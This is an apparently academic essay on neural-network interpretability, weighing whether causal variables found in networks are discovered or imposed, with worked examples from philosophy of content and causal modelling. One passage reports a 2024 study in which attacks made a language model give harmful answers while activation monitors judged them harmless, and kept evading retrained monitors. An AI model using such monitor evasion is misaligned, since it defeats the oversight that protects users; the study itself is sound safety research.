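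Damage to the network is a problem for this view. Suppose a fault keeps h4 at 0. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), h3 and h4 are then both 0, which is the state for "the second pair matches", so the network wrongly answers "yes". We would like to say that the state misrepresents the pair. But if content depends only on what the state does now, we could equally say that it correctly records that the third object is no larger than the fourth, because in the damaged network h3 and h4 differ only when the third object is 1 and the fourth is 0.

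The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a general problem with defining a part's function as just something it is currently disposed to do. Under that definition, a part can't have a function that it fails to perform. Defenders of causal roles can reply that they mean the part's normal role, but then they have to explain what makes it normal.

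On other theories, what a state represents depends on its history. For Karen Neander, a part of an organism has the function of doing whatever led natural selection to favour parts of that type. Fred Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and that it can acquire this function through learning. For Shea, content depends on a system's task functions, which are outcomes that the system produces reliably across a range of conditions and that evolution, learning or the system's own survival has stabilised. Shea also counts outcomes that someone designed the system to produce. Neander's view concerns organisms, but on the other two views, training could give h3 and h4 the function of recording whether the second pair matches, and the damaged network would then be malfunctioning.

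Shea accepts that a system formed by chance would have no content at first. Two identical networks with different histories could therefore differ in what they represent. A network's history can determine whether its behavior is a mistake, even though it doesn't help us predict that behavior.

The theories also differ about a network trained for one purpose and used for another. Counting 1s gives the same answers as the equality task on single bits, so an engineer could use a network trained on that task, unchanged, to check that four-bit messages contain an even number of 1s.

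If content comes from causal role, the internal states keep their place in the network, and their content changes only because the inputs now stand for parts of a message. On Dretske's view, the states still represent what training recruited them to indicate, at least until further learning recruits them for something else. Neander's definition would apply only by analogy, with training in place of natural selection. It would also favour the original function. But a function can lapse, as flight did for penguins, whose ancestors' forelimbs were once selected for it. If engineers kept selecting copies of the network for how well they checked messages, its old function could lapse too.

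Shea's theory allows both functions at once, one from learning and one from design. Shea compares this to using a glow worm as a switch that turns on the heating when it gets dark. But design cannot be the original source of content, because it depends on what the designer already has in mind.

Language models are normally reused in this way. Developers train them to predict text, then train them further with other objectives, and users set them new tasks in a prompt. Harding thinks it is unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt can give a model new functions, and avoids the question by letting the researcher specify the task. This makes the conditions testable, but what a state represents may depend on which task the researcher chose.

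### Why steering is weaker evidence

Researchers can change a model's behaviour without having found the mechanism behind it, as Joshi and colleagues stress in the case of refusal. Suppose that adding a certain vector to a model's activations makes its replies more polite. The vector might only make "please" and "thank you" more likely, and it could do that even if nothing in the model normally recorded how polite a reply was. So the effect alone doesn't show that the vector is the model's representation of politeness.

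The dormant unit h2 in Makelov and colleagues' three-unit network can control the output without representing anything. Adding 1 to h2 always raises the output by 2, so changing h2 can produce any output. But h2 never varies in ordinary runs, so it carries no information and fails Harding's information condition.

To support the stronger claim about politeness, a researcher would need to find that activations along the vector differ between polite and rude replies when nobody intervenes. Erasing that difference should also make the model worse at matching the tone a user asks for.

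Failed steering is also hard to interpret. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which probes predicted a concept accurately but steering along the same direction did not reliably change behaviour. The model may not use that direction, or the method may rest on a wrong assumption about how the model stores the concept. According to *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), such methods commonly assume that a concept is a single linear direction, confined to one layer and the same in every context. They work less well when these assumptions are false.

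### How analysts name variables

Even when a state meets all three conditions, the analyst has to choose a name for what it represents. B2 stands for "the second pair matches", but on single bits, "the second pair contains an even number of 1s" is true of exactly the same inputs. A probe for one therefore also detects the other, and erasing or correcting one also erases or corrects the other, so no experiment with these inputs can favour either name.

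Inputs other than 0 and 1 can distinguish "matches" from "has an even total". The numbers 2 and 0 differ, but their sum is even. If we give them to the hand-built network as its second pair, h3 is 2 and h4 is 0, which is the state for "different". "Matches" is therefore the better name for this network. But if a network had been trained only on 0 and 1, training would not have selected its response to 2. That response can still settle the content under a theory based on causal role, but a theory based on history may leave both names open.

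*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) traces this difficulty to what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. If several things can cause a state, we need a reason to say that it represents one of them rather than "this or that".

Dretske's best-known example concerns ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them towards magnetic north, which leads them down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim upwards and die. We can describe the magnets as giving a false signal about oxygen or a true one about the local magnetic field. Natural selection is consistent with both descriptions, because the magnets helped the bacteria find the sediment only by following the field.

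With a network, we can at least look for inputs that have one property but not the other. If nobody can find any, Harding accepts that it may be indeterminate which property the activations represent.

Many labels get much less scrutiny. Researchers often have a language model read texts that activate a feature and describe the feature, then check whether the description predicts which new texts activate it. Joshi and colleagues point out that a successful prediction is evidence only of correlation, and that such descriptions can score highly even on random structure. The "aquarium" feature that made a model write about "Aquaman" shows how such a label can mislead.

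### What carries the content

Philosophers call the thing that has a content the vehicle of that content. In a printed sentence, the vehicle is the ink. Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, urged researchers to state explicitly what the vehicles are in neural networks. In the hand-built network, they are pairs of neurons. After a rotation, there may be no neuron or group of neurons that has the content by itself. Geiger and colleagues take up Shea's suggestion that the vehicle could be a set of points in activation space.

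The two-unit "and" network has vehicles of this kind. Its hidden units are at (0.94, 0.34) on the input (1, 0) and at (0.60, 1.28) on (1, 1). Both units change value between the two inputs, but both points lie on the line 0.94·h1 + 0.34·h2 = 1. Being on that line represents that x1 is 1. The line is more abstract than a neuron, but the activations are on it whenever x1 is 1, and the rest of the network responds accordingly.

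Circuit M* is harder to accept as an example of representation, because D1 records whether the first pair matches but has no effect on the answer. Geiger and colleagues identify the vehicle for "the first pair matches" with an operation, because they say a set of points alone can't be the vehicle here. The operation fixes D1 and replaces the function of D2, which holds the answer. When the first pair matches, the operation for "match" changes nothing and the operation for "mismatch" reverses the answer. Geiger and colleagues argue that, in this sense, the circuit already represents the match and meets all three of Harding's conditions.

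One reason to accept such vehicles is that distributed representation in trained networks already requires vehicles other than single neurons. Another is that the operations are well defined and give us full control over B1. If content comes from causal role, it's hard to see what more a vehicle could need.

But it is doubtful that M* meets the use condition. Harding's test erases the information about the first pair while leaving other information unchanged, so the result depends on what we hold fixed. If we hold D2 fixed and scramble D1, every answer stays the same and M* fails. If we instead hold fixed whether D1 and D2 agree, which is the translated B2, D2 has to change along with D1, so the answers get worse and M* passes. Harding would have us control for information that the later part of the system could plausibly read. In M*, that part only copies D2 and never compares it with D1,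 which favours holding D2 fixed, the version of the test that M* fails.

An operation is also something a researcher does to the circuit. In Harding's account, the vehicle is what interacts with the rest of the system, but nobody replaces D2's function in an ordinary run of M*. If we accept operations as vehicles anyway, Sutter and colleagues' theorem would imply that a network represents the variables of every algorithm the theorem covers. Saying that a network represents a match would then tell us little about how it works.

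When we want to explain more than one fixed behaviour, Geiger and colleagues find it sensible to require, as Shea has, that a representation be central to how a system handles new cases. The B1 in M* would probably not qualify, because if M* learned to compare arrows as well as faces, the change that made its answers right would have to happen in D2, whatever happened to D1.

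## Are causal variables discovered or imposed?

Although we can compute the result of every possible edit to circuit M*, people can still disagree about whether it has B1. Those who think researchers discover causal variables expect a right answer, because only some ways of dividing a system into variables follow its structure. Those who think researchers impose them expect the answer to depend on the analyst. Philosophers of science call the general version of this dispute the problem of variable choice. *The Problem of Variable Choice* (Woodward, 2015) assumes that some variables are better than others for causal analysis, and notes that researchers who use different variables can reach different conclusions about what causes what.

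### Two descriptions of one system

*Variable Definition and Causal Inference* (Spirtes, 2007) gives an example in which a change of variables turns a single arrow into a loop. A system has two quantities, A and B, which change in steps. If we fix the background influences at convenient values, A returns to 1 at every step, and B becomes three times A's previous value. Left alone, the system stays at A = 1 and B = 3.

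Now we describe the same system by two other quantities:

C = 2A + B
D = A + 2B

We can always recover A and B from C and D, because A = (2C − D)/3 and B = (2D − C)/3. The table shows what happens when we change one variable for a single step without changing the other variable in its pair.

| Change | A, B | C, D | A, B one step later | C, D one step later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 3 | 5, 7 | 1, 3 | 5, 7 |
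| A alone, to 2 | 2, 3 | 7, 8 | 1, 6 | 8, 13 |
| B alone, to 6 | 1, 6 | 8, 13 | 1, 3 | 5, 7 |
| C alone, to 8 | 3, 2 | 8, 7 | 1, 9 | 11, 19 |
| D alone, to 10 | 0, 5 | 5, 10 | 1, 0 | 2, 1 |

Changing A alone raises the next value of B from 3 to 6, while changing B alone has no effect on A. Someone who uses A and B will draw one arrow, from A to B. But changing C alone raises the next value of D from 7 to 19, and changing D alone lowers the next value of C from 5 to 2. Someone who uses C and D will draw arrows in both directions and conclude that the system contains a feedback loop.

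Both descriptions predict every row correctly, but they differ on which actions change only one variable. For example, to raise C by 3 without changing D, we have to raise A by 2 and lower B by 1.

Someone who started with C and D would define A as a mixture of them, so we can't call C and D artificial just because their definitions mix A and B. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point in 1955 with the invented word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but the two words lead to conflicting predictions about the other emeralds. The definition of "grue" mentions a date, but so would the definition of "green" for people who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen".

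*Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt, 2016) extends Spirtes's result to linear structural equation models, a general class in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus a background term. It then considers how far the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler systems, could help researchers choose between such sets of variables.

### The case for discovery

The discovery view requires only that some sets of variables are worse than others for reasons that don't depend on the analyst. Several sets can still be equally good. As Spirtes points out, measuring height in feet instead of inches affects no causal conclusion. Many researchers in causal representation learning make the stronger assumption that the world has one privileged set of true factors, a picture that Joshi and colleagues call "platonic".

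Being able to set the variables independently is not enough, because we can give C and D any pair of values. Choosing the simpler description works better here, since one arrow is simpler than a loop. But the original algorithm has six arrows and circuit M* has seven, so if we preferred fewer arrows, we would describe M* in terms of B1 and B2, even though its D1 does nothing. Leaving D1 out would reduce the count to five, but the description would no longer cover the whole circuit.

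Statistical independence is another possible sign of good variables. In one of Spirtes's examples, the original variables are the positions of two particles that do not affect each other and vary independently. C and D, defined from the positions as before, tend to rise and fall together, although neither affects the other and no hidden cause affects both. Casini et al. (2021) use independent components of the data to look for badly defined variables such as total cholesterol. But independence doesn't always single out one set of variables. If both positions follow bell curves of the same width, their sum and difference are also independent, and so are infinitely many other pairs.

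The particle example also suggests a physical test. We can move one particle without touching the other, but to change C and leave D alone, we would have to move both at the same moment by coordinated amounts. No mechanism could do this reliably for distant particles without a signal faster than light. Spirtes accepts that this may make the positions the right variables in this case, but doubts that the test applies to most systems people study. IQ and personality do not occupy separate regions of space, and neither do GDP and inflation. People also seldom know in advance whether passing a law or giving a drug will change one variable or several.

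Each neuron's value in a network has its own place in the computer's memory, so a test based on location would favour neurons over B1 and B2 in the trained equality network, which share the same neurons much as GDP and inflation share an economy. Someone who thinks researchers discovered B1 in that network therefore can't rely on location.

Even a test that separated A from C might not tell us how much detail a variable should have. In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, Franklin-Hall (2016) argues that an interventionist theory of explanation can't account for the level at which scientists explain things. One possible remedy is to require explanatory causes to cover the whole range of causal possibilities, but according to Franklin-Hall, this favours explanations so general that they are almost empty. The problem remains even if we balance this requirement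 against stability, which is how well an explanation holds up in different circumstances, and also require a cause to be exactly as specific as the effect calls for.

We could define an almost trivial variable in the equality network with two values, "in a state that leads to yes" and "in a state that leads to no". Every state has one of these values, and interventions on the variable always have the predicted effect. But we would learn nothing about how the network reaches its answer.

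*Real Patterns*, a 1991 essay by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, proposes a standard that works at any level. A pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of some data than a list of every item, whether or not anybody has noticed it. Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. Certain groups of five cells, known as gliders, reappear one square further along a diagonal every four steps. Someone who tracks gliders can predict the grid far ahead without computing each cell, although the prediction may fail if a glider hits something unexpected. Gliders do not appear in the rule, just as B1 does not appear in a network's code.

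Dennett also accepts that two people can find different real patterns in the same data. One person might use a simple pattern with many exceptions, and another a complicated pattern with few. If both patterns predict well enough for their users, Dennett thinks no further fact makes one of them the true pattern. By this standard, a short algorithm with an IIA of 0.90 and a longer one with an IIA of 0.95 could both describe real patterns in a network. Dennett's account therefore supports the claim that these patterns exist without an observer, but not that a network has one correct set of variables.

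### The case for imposition

The best-known version of the view that causal variables are imposed is Searle's claim that what an object computes depends on an observer. A more careful version starts from the choices researchers make before they test anything: the algorithm, the inputs, the layer, the kind of map, which interventions count, and what score is good enough.

Changing one of these choices can reverse the verdict on the same network. Circuit M* has B1 if we allow every one-to-one translation, but not if we allow only rotations. The hand-built equality network has B1 on inputs of 0 and 1, but not on real numbers in general. If we put no limit on the map, we can find almost any algorithm that solves the task in the network, by Sutter and colleagues' theorem. On the imposition view, a verdict that varies with the analyst's choices describes those choices at least as much as the network.

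The names of variables may also come from the analyst. Joshi and colleagues warn that people tend to project human concepts onto structures that may be quite alien. Their example is topic models, which group words that tend to occur together. Researchers then label the groups, and the labels can make arbitrary groups seem meaningful.

Practical limits also influence the choice of variables. *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* argues that scientists should justify their variables by the measurements, data and modelling techniques available to them, and calls this constraint the "tyranny of availability". A researcher could defend DAS on these grounds, since a rotation is much easier to search for than an arbitrary map.

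The weakness of the imposition view is that researchers choose which algorithms to test but don't determine the results. Wu and colleagues tested four algorithms on Alpaca with the same kind of map, and only two did well. The case for imposition is strongest where no result could have counted against the algorithm, as with the map in Sutter and colleagues' proof.

### Fixing the interventions

On a middle view, the claim that a network has B1 is incomplete until we specify which interventions we permit, but once we do, its truth does not depend on what anyone thinks.

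Spirtes uses a variable much like B1 to show why the interventions matter. Suppose two objects are each 0 or 1, and a variable records whether they match. If both are 1, changing either one produces a mismatch. Someone who describes the system by the match and the first object will hold the first object fixed and change the second, while someone who describes it by the match and the second object will do the reverse. Neither description is more natural, so "change the match" is ambiguous if the match is our only variable.

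For the equality task, this ambiguity is harmless because the answer is the same either way. But suppose the network also had a second output that copied the first object. Creating a mismatch by changing the first object would change that output, but creating one by changing the second object would not, so "the effect of a mismatch" on that output would be undefined.

Whether a variable is well defined can therefore depend on the effect we want to study. In *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, Dong proposes that an intervention is well defined if the effect of interest is well defined and the intervention is a suitable way to identify it. A forum post, *But Where Do the Variables of My Causal Model Come From*, suggests that total cholesterol could be a good variable for studying a disease that depends only on the total, even though it is a bad one for heart disease.

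Joshi and colleagues base their version of the middle view on affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's word for what an environment makes possible for a particular agent. They argue that what people can find in a network depends on how they can interact with it, just as the two iron filings could be told apart only with a magnet. On their view, a new kind of interaction may reveal structure we have no word for.

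Joshi and colleagues ask whether changing a coordinate has stable and predictable effects, not whether the coordinate matches some true variable. They treat two descriptions as equivalent if the two agree under every available interaction. They compare such descriptions to Cartesian and polar coordinates, which express the same geometric relations, and connect this to structuralism, the view that science gives us knowledge of relations and not of things in themselves.

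The example of the filings illustrates a claim about what people can know better than a claim about what exists. One filing was magnetised before anyone fetched a magnet, so the available interactions limited only what people could find out. Networks also differ from the filings because researchers can already read and overwrite every activation. Even so, no edit can distinguish between two descriptions that are exact translations of each other, since both predict the same result.

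M* and the original algorithm are equivalent if we permit every edit. But if we permit only edits that set D1 or D2 to a constant, M* lacks B1, because setting B1 requires replacing the function of D2. Affordances explain why the two conclusions differ, but anyone who claims that M* really lacks B1 still needs a reason to exclude the other edits.

### Symmetries

Another proposal is to look for what stays the same when we change the description. A symmetry of a function is a change to its input that leaves its output unchanged. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) gives the example of f(z) = |z|, where replacing z with −z makes no difference.

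*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) argues that existing definitions of interpretability do not specify how to test for it or design models that have it. The paper hypothesizes that four symmetries are enough to define interpretability: inference equivariance, information invariance, concept-closure invariance and structural invariance. In mathematics, a quantity is invariant if a transformation leaves it unchanged, and a function is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in a corresponding way. The basic condition for causal abstraction resembles equivariance because it requires the same final state whether we translate before or after running the model.

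Joshi and colleagues explain the idea with two internal descriptions of a model that are transformations of each other and lead to the same behaviour. If a researcher's explanation changes when we switch between the descriptions, the change must come from the choice of description and not from the model.

The hand-built equality network has a symmetry of this kind. Exchanging the values of h1 and h2 never affects the output, because later layers use only their sum. This symmetry follows from the weights, so nobody had to choose it. An explanation of the answer should not depend on which of the two is active. "The first pair differs" meets this condition, but "the first object is larger" does not.

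Other requirements come from the user. *The Standard Interpretable Model* sets three conditions for a model to be interpretable to users with limited reasoning ability: concept alignment, formal interaction and bounded reasoning. A variable that one user can work with may be too complicated for another, even if both study the same network.

Joshi and colleagues object that the proposal doesn't specify how breaking a symmetry would make an existing method fail. They also think it may produce a streetlight effect, where people search only where it is easiest to look. If researchers accept only structure that respects symmetries convenient for people, they may overlook other structure that affects what the model does.

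### Purposes and proxy tasks

Geiger and colleagues relate the choice of variables to what people want to explain. They hold that a good explanation suits the goals, interests, limitations and background knowledge of its users. Researchers often need explanations that extend to new cases, because they usually see only a small sample of a system's behaviour and a task such as summarising a text has no exact boundaries.

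This is why Geiger and colleagues can accept B1 in M* for one fixed behaviour but, for predicting new cases, want an algorithm whose variables correspond to something "native to how the system works". They suggest that the right restrictions on maps may differ between brains and artificial networks.

A choice that depends on interests in this way isn't arbitrary. People choose whether to explain sixteen answers or an open-ended ability, but their interests don't affect which variables will predict the answers to new questions.

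Nanda, Engels and colleagues go further in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). As Joshi and colleagues describe the position, researchers should choose proxy tasks where success would bring them closer to an ultimate goal, and judge methods by the results. A sparse autoencoder may reconstruct activations accurately and still be useless for the goal, so its reconstruction error is a poor measure of progress. Such a pragmatist could leave open whether a model has B1, as long as a method based on B1 catches errors that other methods miss.

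Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy may not carry over to the goal, because the proxy may not rule out rival explanations. They cite a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues, in which probes built on sparse autoencoders failed when the data changed. They think the training data had not determined which features should carry over. They take this as a reason to improve how researchers constrain and evaluate these autoencoders rather than to give them up.

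A pragmatist can respond by adding more varied proxy tasks, and Joshi and colleagues agree that extensive testing solves part of the problem. They propose instead working out which changes in the data are likely to make a method fail, but they leave checking such predictions before the failures occur to future work. Their reply gives a good reason not to trust success on a narrow proxy. It doesn't yet show that researchers who try to identify causal variables will anticipate failures better than those who test more widely.

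### One variable in many systems

The same variable may take very different physical forms. Hilary Putnam argued in 1967 that pain cannot be one particular kind of brain state, because an octopus could be in pain with a very different brain. Philosophers call a property multiply realisable if different physical states can play its role. B1 appears to be multiply realisable. In the hand-built network it corresponds to two neurons, and in the trained network to a set of rotated coordinates. If a chimpanzee compares pairs in the same way, B1 corresponds to yet another physical state in its brain.

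This can support the discovery view. If all these systems succeed and fail in the same cases because they compare the members of each pair, then B1 captures something they share that a separate list of neurons for each system would leave out.

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim raised a difficulty for such arguments in 1992 with the example of jade, which turned out to be two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If all our samples are jadeite, we have little reason to expect the same results from nephrite. Similarly, if two networks have nothing in common except that some map relates each to B1, what we learn about B1 in one may not hold in the other. Goodman's question about green and grue was also about which words let us generalize to new cases.

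A single network can also produce the same behaviour from many internal states. In 2024, Bailey and colleagues searched for inputs that would make a language model give harmful answers while monitoring tools classified its activations as harmless. The monitors missed nearly all of these cases, and the attacks still produced harmful answers over 90 per cent of the time. The team then retrained a monitor on the attacks it had missed, found new attacks that evaded it, and repeated this more than 70 times.

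These attacks are evidence against equating "harmful" with one fixed pattern of activations. The model could still have such a variable, because one value can correspond to many patterns, just as "the first pair differs" corresponds to both (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the hand-built network. But if the patterns share nothing except the harmful answer, "harmful" is as uninformative as "in a state that leads to yes". To support the discovery view, researchers would have to find something else the patterns have in common, such as similar responses to new inputs or to the same edit.

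### What each position predicts

The positions lead to different expectations about when people should find the same variables.

| Position | Different methods | Different analysts | Separately trained networks | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Agree even when their assumptions differ | Converge even if they start with different algorithms | Share variables if they solve the task in the same way | Careful methods keep finding conflicting variables, and further tests do not reduce the conflict |
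| Imposition | Agree only if they share assumptions | Agree only if they make the same choices | Fit the same algorithm whenever the choices are loose enough | Very different choices keep leading to the same variables, which also predict new behaviour |
| Fixed interventions, including affordances | Agree if they permit the same interventions | Agree after settling what to permit | May or may not agree | Conflicts remain after everyone permits the same interventions |
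| Symmetries | Agree apart from differences that the symmetries allow | Agree if they require the same symmetries | Can be compared after removing those differences | Explanations that respect the symmetries still conflict, or fail no less often than others |
| Purpose | Agree if they serve the same purpose | Differ when their purposes differ | Share variables that help with a shared purpose | One set of variables serves every purpose best |
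| Pragmatism | Need not agree | Need not agree if they succeed on the tasks | Need not agree | Methods that pass varied proxy tasks keep failing in use, while methods that identify variables do not |

Joshi and colleagues consider agreement between methods easier to study than whether any method has recovered the true factors. But two methods that both allow only linear maps may agree because of that shared assumption, so agreement would be most informative between methods that make different assumptions.

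Finding B1 in ten trained networks would be weak evidence that it was discovered if the same procedure also found it in ten untrained ones. Finding B1 in only some trained networks would also be weak evidence that it was imposed, because networks may solve the same task by different methods. In the hierarchical equality task, one network could compare the members of each pair while another counts the 1s. A researcher who found B1 only in the first network would then be right about both.

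### Disputes of fact and disputes about "has"

Joshi and colleagues distinguish two standards for an explanation. An explanation is ontologically faithful if it describes what is really there, and instrumentally adequate if it serves its purpose, such as prediction or control. A "deception feature" in a language model might be useful without describing what is really there. They think interpretability researchers often imply that an explanation is faithful when they have shown only that it is useful.

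In 2011, Chalmers suggested testing whether a dispute is merely about a word by no longer using the word and seeing what disagreement remains. Suppose two researchers disagree about whether a language model has a variable for honesty. If they stop using the word "has", one may predict that a certain edit will make the model more honest on unfamiliar prompts, while the other predicts that it will work only on prompts like those used in the search. This dispute is factual, and they can settle it by trying the edit on unfamiliar prompts.

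In the dispute about M*, by contrast, both sides can agree that changing D1 alone never changes the answer, that the translated edit changes it as the algorithm predicts, and that no rotation will find B1. They can also agree about which parts would have to change if the circuit learned a new task. They can then disagree only about whether to call this "having" B1.

Someone who thinks causal variables are discovered may still insist that only one of the two descriptions follows the circuit's real divisions. The philosopher David Lewis, for example, held that some properties are more natural than others, regardless of anyone's interests. This is a claim about the world and not only about a word, but no edit to M* could provide evidence for or against it.

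Researchers can report which map they used, which interventions they allowed and which inputs they tested without taking a side on whether causal variables are discovered or imposed. If they write only that a network has B1, readers may assume that the same map will work on untested inputs, but whether it does is an empirical question.
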